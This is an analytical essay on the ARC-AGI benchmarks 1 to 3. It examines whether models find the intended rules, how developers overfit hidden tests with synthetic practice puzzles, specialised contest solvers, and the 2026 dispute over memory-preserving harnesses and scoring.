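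The high-effort results do not establish the effect of the training data. The model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, but it tended to finish easier tasks first, and ARC Prize excluded the run from its leaderboard. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the 300 tasks and test both versions with the same number of samples.

Results from newer models are a better argument that reasoning mattered more than exposure. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. These models had presumably also seen plenty of public ARC material, so exposure alone doesn't produce a high score. Exposure may still help a model that can reason, but the o3 results don't show by how much.

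### Did o3 find the intended rules?

ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated, and the scores above are out of date. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that reasoning models have overtaken people on it. They wanted to know whether such models solve the puzzles as the designers intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format that Mitchell, a member of the group, had built with others around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

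The researchers gave 480 puzzles to the released o3, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to write down the rule as well as draw the grid. The researchers judged every rule by hand as intended if it used the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations for some other reason, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

In one puzzle, the solver should delete the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and delete the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and it produced the wrong grid on the test question. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the least common numbers and returned the second smallest, which happened to be right.

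o3 drew 75.6% of the grids correctly when it read the puzzles as text, worked at medium effort and could run Python code. People had scored 73% in an earlier study. o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate how well a model grasps the intended concepts.

The comparison with people is not quite fair to o3. The people saw coloured pictures, while the model saw rows of digits, which encourage rules about numbers, and nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with digits. The researchers also could not classify the rules behind 19% of people's correct answers. A model's written rule may not reflect how it reached its answer, although the grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Still, o3 gave the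 intended rule for nearly three quarters of its correct answers, so shortcuts inflated its score but did not produce most of it.

When the researchers supplied the puzzles as pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of them. With pictures, accuracy understated o3's ability to find the rules, because it often found the rule but failed to draw the correct grid.

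In a further experiment on ARC-AGI-1, the same group replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. In two runs on the public evaluation set, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, averaged 79% with digits and 65% with symbols. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits. This is plausible, but language models may also handle grids of punctuation less well for reasons unrelated to ARC. Trying the same swap on an unfamiliar kind of grid puzzle would help to separate the two explanations.

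ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. The paper tests eight open-weight reasoning models, which excludes o3. The models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Having trained on the old puzzles may explain part of the difference, but some of the new ones may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the count over the original grid instead of as a separate bar.

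Each new puzzle has ten test questions on the same rule, while an ARC-AGI-1 task often has only one. The best model got at least one question right on 93% of the puzzles but got all ten right on only 23%. A benchmark with one question per rule can therefore give full credit to a solver that only partly understands the rule.

Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of real abstraction. In the best model, puzzles that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had more similar internal representations than puzzles that call for different ones. This held even among puzzles that looked alike. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers.

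Their most striking result came from a model with just 18 million parameters, which they trained from scratch using only the new puzzles' own demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it answered 18% of the test questions correctly. With 24, it answered 77% correctly, compared with 63% for the best of the eight reasoning models, which was given three.

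## Learning a hidden test through similar tasks on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3-preview scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1. In May, the public version of o3 scored 3.0% on the new benchmark. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5% for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. ARC Prize had not published the tasks used for the official scores, so developers could not train on the answers. It nevertheless believes that leading models have overfitted to the benchmark by learning from large numbers of similar tasks.

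### What ARC Prize kept and changed

The format stayed the same (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), so researchers could reuse their existing software, including programs that generate practice puzzles.

According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, which left them open to brute-force search. ARC-AGI-2 tasks are harder and usually combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the colour of a shape's outline determines whether it goes on the left or the right.

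Longer rules are much harder to find by search. A program that can choose from 100 basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring an object, can try all 10,000 possible two-step rules, but there are 10 billion possible five-step rules.

ARC Prize also tested the tasks on 407 members of the public. It kept a task only if at least two people solved it, so the often-quoted statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true because of how the tasks were selected. That figure describes the group as a whole, while individuals solved about 66% of the test grids they attempted. The best models now score well above a typical tester.

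The organisers then divided the evaluation tasks into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, and balanced them so that people's average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between sets. The public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 had been easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare.

Another change dealt with leaks through repeated scoring. During the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues ranked teams on the semi-private set. They scored each entry on the private set only once, after the contest closed and the team published its code. Three teams appear in both the contest standings and the final top five, and all three scored lower on the private set. The largest fall was from 11.94% to 6.53%. Luck alone could explain a fall of that size on 120 tasks, and the teams may have changed their programs in between. The lower scores could also be the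 result of teams picking the versions that happened to do well in the standings.

### How to practise for a test nobody has seen

Scoring the private set once does not stop developers from training on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this:

1. A developer asks a language model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. A model tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
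3. A program checks the answers. ARC puzzles suit this because every answer is an exact grid.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The developer repeats the process with the improved model, which can solve harder puzzles.

Millions of practice puzzles may cover the range of possible tasks so densely that a hidden task closely resembles one the model has already practised. The model then has much less, or perhaps nothing, to work out during the test.

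Practising on puzzles modelled on the public tasks works best when the public and private tasks come from the same distribution, as if the organisers had drawn both from one pool. Each hidden task is then new but of a familiar kind, so puzzles that imitate the public tasks well also resemble the private ones. Balancing the two sets for difficulty made the public set a fair preview of the private one, but also a better model for practice puzzles.

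When reviewers judged that a single program could solve two tasks, ARC Prize removed the overlap, so no public task should reveal the answer to a private one. But Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, an account of a small ARC solver, that every concept needed for the evaluation tasks appears in the training tasks.

By the earlier arithmetic, 100 basic operations give a million three-step rules, so two million practice puzzles could cover each rule twice. The same number of puzzles could cover only one in 5,000 of the five-step rules. For the rest, the model would have to combine familiar operations in new ways. A high score on complex tasks therefore probably requires some reasoning as well as practice. ARC Prize similarly says that this kind of overfitting became possible because reasoning models can handle tasks somewhat different from those they trained on.

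Developers have the tools to produce practice puzzles on this scale. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) lists three programs that generate ARC-like tasks. One of them, ReARC, can produce new examples of all 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which despite its title describes a solver, reports a collection of more than 2.3 million artificial tasks.

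At least one large company, the chipmaker NVIDIA, has prepared such material for reinforcement learning. In its published dataset, *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, a model has to solve ARC puzzles by writing Python code. Each entry includes the correct grid, so a program can check the result. The entries are labeled "ultra_v3", which suggests that NVIDIA used them to train a version of Nemotron Ultra, one of its general-purpose language models. This does not show that OpenAI or Google did the same.

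### The colour codes in Gemini's reasoning

ARC Prize's main published evidence of overfitting comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gives models each puzzle as rows of digits, and its prompt mentions neither the benchmark nor colours. While working on a task, the model wrote: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

In ARC's colour scheme, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The model is unlikely to have taken these pairings from another common scheme, since in the standard numbering of terminal colours 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. It apparently recognised an ARC puzzle from the layout of the digits and remembered which colours the digits stand for.

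This is good evidence that the model was familiar with the format, but it could easily have gained that familiarity by accident. ARC puzzles are widespread on the internet, often in colour, so a model could learn the colour scheme even if nobody at Google had generated practice puzzles.

A model that knows the colours still has to work out the rule that solves each puzzle. Knowing them may help a little, because a model that thinks of the digits as colours is less likely to try to add them up. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes another solver, whose prompt states that each digit represents a colour. The quotation from Gemini does not show how many points it gained from knowing the colours.

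Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize acknowledge that they cannot measure precisely how much this kind of overfitting helps or determine whether it is accidental or intentional.

The experiment in which Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols does not settle the size of the effect either. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse with symbols on ARC-AGI-2, as it had on ARC-AGI-1, but models are sensitive to formatting in general. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* compared nine ways of writing the grids and found that a poor choice lowered performance by roughly 10%. The experiment could also miss much of the benefit of practice, because a model that has learned from a million puzzles how ARC rules tend to work can still use that knowledge when the grid contains question marks instead of digits.

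### NVARC and practice done in advance

The 2025 contest is a clearer example, because the winners had to publish their methods. It drew 1,455 teams and offered a grand prize of $700,000 for a score of 85%, which nobody won. Programs ran offline and had 12 hours to solve 240 tasks, using about $50 of computing per run, or roughly $0.20 per task. The top score on the private set was 24.03%, by NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget.

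According to NVIDIA, long chains of reasoning would not fit into the contest's time limit, so the team did the difficult reasoning in the months before the test. It used large language models to break puzzles down into concepts and build new puzzles in several stages. NVARC lists 103,000 artificial puzzles and another 3.2 million altered versions. The team trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters on such puzzles. During the contest, the team used test-time training to adjust the model to each new puzzle, along with a version of the Tiny Recursive Model described below.

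NVIDIA says the final models only had to recognise and adapt patterns. This is very close to the overfitting that ARC Prize describes, although the contest allowed it and the team disclosed it. NVIDIA still presented the result as a breakthrough in "AGI-style reasoning".

NVARC's entry builds on the ARChitects' winning system from the 2024 contest, which had scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC also improved the method and had twice the computing power, so the artificial puzzles don't explain the whole difference. Still, NVARC scored far above the 3.0% of the general-purpose o3, even though the team had never seen the private tasks and its program had no use beyond grid puzzles.

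The 2026 contest may raise the best score. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report reaching 31.53% in the standings by combining NVARC's program with one that searches for rules without a neural network. The search program alone solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December 2026. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize will go to the top score because this is the last official contest to use ARC-AGI-2. The winning score can be below the 85% that the organisers required in previous years.

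### The Tiny Recursive Model

A much smaller system shows even more plainly that a good score does not require general ability. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network with 7 million parameters that won the contest's prize for the best paper. It does not write out an answer once from start to finish, as a language model does, but keeps revising a complete one:

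1. The network starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer and some scratch space, which is a set of numbers that it can change.
2. It updates the scratch space six times and then uses it to revise the answer. It goes through this cycle three times.
3. It repeats the second step for up to 16 rounds, starting each from the previous answer. During training, it learns from its errors after every round.

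The network learned only from ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 versions of each by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. The network learned a separate label for each puzzle, so it had to train on a puzzle's demonstrations before it could solve that puzzle. The final answer was the most common one across the 1,000 versions.

The model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37.0% and 4.9% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison somewhat favors the small model because its scores come from the public tasks. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) adds that the small model used far more computation than the contest allowed. A version adapted to the contest's limits scored 6.67% on the semi-private set, according to *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*.

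The design is useful for more than ARC. With fresh training, one version solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus and another solved 85.3% of a set of large mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none. But each network can do only the kind of puzzle it trained on. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also write software and summarise a contract, so comparing the two systems' ARC scores would be a poor way to judge which is closer to general AI.

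More recently, the IT company Cognizant trained a network with 75 million parameters only on ARC data (*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network scored 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about the same as o3-preview scored on the semi-private tasks in its cheaper run. On ARC-AGI-2, the same network scored about 17%, and a combination of eight networks scored about 22%.

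### Poetiq's refinement loop

The company Poetiq raised a score without training a model. It wrote a harness that runs an existing model in a refinement loop. In such a loop, the software prompts the model for candidate solutions and checks them against the puzzle's demonstration pairs, whose correct outputs are known. It uses the errors to guide the next attempt and repeats until a solution reproduces every pair.

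The table shows what ARC Prize had verified by the end of 2025. NVARC's score comes from the private set.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | about $31 |

Poetiq's harness added 23 points to Gemini's score and multiplied the cost by 38. The gain was roughly 4.4 points for each of about 5.3 doublings in cost, compared with 1.6 points per doubling for o3-preview's repeated attempts on ARC-AGI-1. The difference may partly reflect the different benchmarks and o3-preview's smaller room to improve, but checking answers may also help because it can reject a wrong answer that would win a vote.

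Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, so the method is not specific to Gemini. The model inside the harness did not change, so the 23-point gain is not evidence that it became more capable. The gain does show that a model this capable can solve many more puzzles when it can check its work. Many real tasks offer no such check, but programming often does, because programmers can run their code against tests.

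ARC Prize (2025) concluded from results like these that getting existing systems to 85% was mainly a matter of engineering, but that solving the tasks cheaply would require new ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 85% about seven months later, which supports the conclusion about accuracy.

### Did the scores also reflect better reasoning?

ARC Prize does not think overfitting explains the whole rise. *ARC-AGI-3* also presents ARC-AGI-2 as a success, because its scores rose as AI systems became much better at reasoning. As evidence from outside the benchmark, it cites the spread of coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which many customers found useful enough to pay for. Chollet and colleagues add two results from 2025 that practice on coloured grids cannot explain: AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at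 a major university programming contest.

Scores on grids, code and mathematics could have risen together because developers trained for each of them, so the gains do not prove that a single general ability improved. A program can check answers in all three fields, so developers could use the same cycle of generating, solving and checking problems in each. ARC Prize says that current reasoning models are reliable only where they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers. If developers did train for each field, the training method is general, but a model would still need new data and a new checker for every further field.

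The low scores of 2025 count against the simplest overfitting explanation, that familiarity with coloured grids is enough to solve the harder tasks. The released o3 and the ARChitects' system had each scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-1, but neither got above 3% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores do not rule out overfitting through dense practice on imitations of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which developers could begin making as soon as ARC Prize published examples in March 2025.

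The specialised systems also suggest that practice has limits. Their builders trained them for ARC as hard as they could, but the best have stayed below a third on ARC-AGI-2, while general-purpose models have passed 90%. Reasoning ability is the most natural explanation for much of that gap, but the specialised systems were also small and had to run cheaply. Nobody has reported how a model as large as GPT-5.6 Sol would score if trained only on ARC puzzles, or how GPT-5.6 Sol would score if trained without any.

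It seems most plausible that both explanations are partly right and reinforce each other, because a model that reasons better needs less practice to cover the same range of tasks. If so, a score of 92.5% is good evidence that a model can reason reliably about a familiar kind of problem, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds, which Chollet designed the benchmark to test. ARC Prize reached the same conclusion and deliberately made the private tasks of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

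## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the coloured-grid puzzles of the earlier versions with small video games without instructions. No leading model scored above 1% at the time. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The main difference was that the higher-scoring harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize and OpenAI had been arguing since July about which setup measures a model fairly.

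### The games

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and each cell can be any of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The game doesn't advance until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. In one maze-like game, the player has to deal with guards and moving patrols, but gets no instructions explaining this, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

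The player has to explore the game, work out how it behaves, guess its goal and plan a way to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls these the four parts of "agentic intelligence". The older puzzles mainly tested whether a solver could work out a rule, because the demonstration pairs supplied all the information at the start.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers. The first level is easy enough that random moves occasionally complete it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

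Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore describes the group rather than a typical person, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

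### The defences against targeting

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, which gave developers plenty to imitate. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, half of them semi-private. The private games also cover a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and overlap little with them. A developer can still generate thousands of games that resemble the public 25, but practice on those should help less with the private games.

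ARC Prize also checked that the games differed from each other. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions joined together. This check was lenient. Even two games with identical solutions would only just fail it, because one program would replace two of the same length.

Every model gets the same short prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt also asks the model for its next action and explains that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. It gives no strategy advice, and ARC Prize supplies no tools for running code.

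A single prompt can still suit some models better than others. In its thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a change to the prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models.

### The experiment behind the ban on custom harnesses

ARC Prize originally intended to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, partly because of an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so the whole record did not have to fit into the amount of text the model can read at once.

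On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with a custom harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designers.

These two results only partly support that conclusion. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87, the game with the 97.1% score, as a known environment, but it is not one of the three games that ARC Prize says the harnesses were based on. If ARC Prize's list is complete, Duke's harness worked on one game that its designers had not seen and failed on another. That would still be a good reason to distrust a score from a few games, but it would not show that custom harnesses never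 generalise.

ARC Prize also inferred that its connection between models and the games was not limiting them, since Opus 4.6 could succeed through the same connection. But Duke's harness had changed how the model could use its history, and OpenAI later identified the handling of that history as the main problem.

### How the score works

A model gets no credit for a level that it does not finish. For a finished level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

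level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time. The baseline is the median number of actions used by people who finished the level.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 has a weight of 2, and so on, which gives a total of 15. Suppose a model uses twice the human number of actions on levels 1 to 3 and fails the other two. Each finished level scores (1/2)² = 0.25, so the score for the game is

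(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 0.10, or 10%.

If the model cut out the wasted moves and matched the human baseline on those three levels, it would score 40% without solving any more of the game. Halving the number of actions quadruples a level's score, up to a cap.

Squaring the ratio penalises brute force, which had worked fairly well in a trial contest in the summer of 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture and tried as many of them as possible. It scored 12.58% on the contest's three hidden games. In the full benchmark, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

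Squaring can make scores rise sharply. A model that finishes every level with 3.6 times the human number of actions scores about 8%, while one that uses only 1.26 times the human number scores 63%. Two equally efficient models could also get these scores by finishing different numbers of levels, and the total alone does not show which happened.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different caps on a level's score. The text sets the cap at 115%, but the formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. The difference matters for very good players, because a surplus on one level can make up for wasted moves on another. If a model reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can still score 100% for the game while using about 68% more actions than the baseline on level 5 under the formula, or about 20% more under the text.

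ARC Prize had already relaxed the rules once. At launch, The Decoder reported a cap of 100% and a baseline set by the second-best of the ten players.

### The scores from March to September

The table shows how the best results on the semi-private games changed during 2026. "Standard" is ARC Prize's later name for its generic interface.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
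| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC-AGI-3 scores had changed little in the spring. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and suggests that anyone extending the trend after Sol's result would expect saturation by the end of the year. Saturation came within about two months.

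The models that did poorly on the games were already very good at the older puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly below Sol.

### OpenAI's experiment with memory

OpenAI found Sol's score of 7.8% puzzling, since the model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI looked at its ARC-AGI-3 attempts and blamed the score on two features of ARC Prize's harness.

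Before each move, a reasoning model writes reasoning that the user does not see. The harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages whenever the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of a game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one character, the record can hold at most

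175,000 / 4,096 ≈ 42 pictures.

The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions. Even a model that finished it in that many would lose access to the start of the level before reaching the end.

OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting its oldest part. With both settings, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

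This is good evidence that the harness had lowered Sol's score. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome and used games that anyone could train on. But both runs used the same model, so any training on those games cannot easily explain the 25-point difference.

The experiment does not establish that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI claimed it was. Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on the semi-private games. Sol's original score on those games was much lower than its score on the public ones. If the new settings tripled Sol's semi-private score too, it would be about 22%. A Hacker News user, intenex, quotes an ARC Prize scorecard that gives a higher estimate of roughly 30%.

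### The case for each harness

OpenAI wants testers to run models as customers do. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes this reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions. ARC Prize's own comparison with a person who walks into the testing centre supports OpenAI's argument, because that person remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. Using the Standard harness is more like asking someone with severe memory loss to play from written notes.

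ARC Prize defends the Standard harness mainly as a way to compare models. If every company chooses its own settings, an outsider cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better settings. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. That may be true, but this requirement makes the test harder for the model than it was for the people who set the baseline.

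Even with a shared interface, the companies' models may not have been tested on equal terms. The Decoder reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection for OpenAI's models, which lacked features that Anthropic's connection already had. If it did, some of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 came from the difference in connections.

ARC Prize now reports both a Standard score and a score for the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

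### How much the harness added for Astra

Together, these results and the estimate for Sol let readers compare the effect of the harness with that of the new model.

| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | roughly 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra added about 55 points with the Standard harness and about 70 with OpenAI's settings. Changing the harness added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The change of model made the larger difference, so the headline of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is overstated. But the article rightly criticises reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because that gap reflects the change of harness as well as the change of model.

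ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, the scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, even though one run had reasoning effort set to "none". Picking the best of the six runs therefore has little effect on the 99.9% score. With the Standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Oddly, Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with reasoning set to "none" (35.2%) than with it set to "low" (17.5%). It may have done more of its reasoning in its visible replies when private reasoning was off. The Standard harness keeps those replies but deletes private reasoning.

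Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", in its own shorthand, to plan changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Such notes help with the Standard harness, but apparently could not replace everything the harness discarded.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games, but it observed that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

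Astra cost much more per game than the human testers did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether a product setting counts as targeting

According to The Decoder, Chollet proposed a rule for harnesses after OpenAI's experiment in July. It would exclude harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. It would allow general settings that the model's developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its API customers. Chollet conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

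This rule excludes Duke's harness, which its designers built for the games, but allows retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI was still targeting the test in the broad sense, since it investigated a low score and chose settings that raised it. But the settings contain no information about the games, and customers can use the same memory features for other long tasks, so the additional points reflect an ability that customers get.

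The rule depends more on why a company developed a feature than on what the feature does. Duke's harness also helped a model use its own history, and a company could offer something similar to everyone. Now that ARC Prize publishes Provider Adapter scores, companies have a reason to design their memory features with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, and it would be hard for an outsider to prove that they had.

TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official test but cleared every level with a custom harness built by Nvidia. The model was evidently capable of much of what the games require.

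The results from the two harnesses don't show whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. This matters more than the memory settings, which cannot explain why Astra scored eight times as high as Sol with the Standard harness. Astra may have become better at exploring unfamiliar environments, practised on many artificial games, or both. In February, before the release, Chollet wrote that "numbers will go up fast" if large laboratories targeted ARC-AGI-3 as they had ARC-AGI-2, according to a post quoted in the Hacker News discussion that intenex joined.

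Other leading models soon caught up. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 in early November and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The list does not show which harness produced each result, but Astra appears with its Provider Adapter score, so these figures are probably not comparable with the Standard results from July.

Not all smaller models have matched these gains. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. This pattern is equally consistent with two explanations: the strongest models have become generally better at acting in new environments, or the richest companies have paid for the most practice.

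### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew attention to the score. It also quotes an expert who questions OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". The expert asks under what conditions a system has to be smarter, and with what tools, memory and scaffolding, a problem that Astra's two scores illustrate.

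ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. It explained that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

Chollet commented mainly on the speed. In posts reproduced by Hacker News users, he recalled predicting that a leading model would saturate the benchmark "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". After Astra's result, he wrote that this had happened "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the pace of progress would surprise many people. He evidently took the result as progress, though his forecast had allowed that targeting could lead to an early pass.

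ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, but publicity at the time made the benchmark sound more conclusive. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as a warning signal and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. That view is consistent with ARC Prize's statement, because a system can make progress towards AGI without reaching it. But Chollet's February remark about targeting described a way for scores to rise rapidly without such progress.

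It is also slightly uncertain whether Astra met the benchmark's published pass mark. ARC Prize had required human-level efficiency averaged across all private games, but the published results cover only the semi-private half. The foundation nevertheless wrote that Astra had surpassed human parity on its efficiency measure. The remaining 55 games would probably not change the result much, but testing Astra on them would mean sending the most closely guarded set to OpenAI's servers.

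### The rules for accepting scores

ARC Prize runs the tests for its verified leaderboard itself. It uses a single run rather than an average of several. It turns off tools such as code execution by default and does not allow web search, which could leak the hidden tasks. If it believes someone has manipulated a result, it can remove the score and bar the company from future tests. A panel of three academics, including Melanie Mitchell, reviews the general approach but not each result.

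Independent developers have to publish their full solution. ARC Prize then accepts a new score only if the program's public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 margin is too wide to catch much overfitting among low scores. A program that scored 14% on the public games by memorising them and 0% on the semi-private ones would still pass.

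ARC Prize's documents contradict each other on whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The available scores support the April paper, which describes the public games as easier. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and 1.4%, and ARC Prize said this was because it had deliberately made the public games easier.

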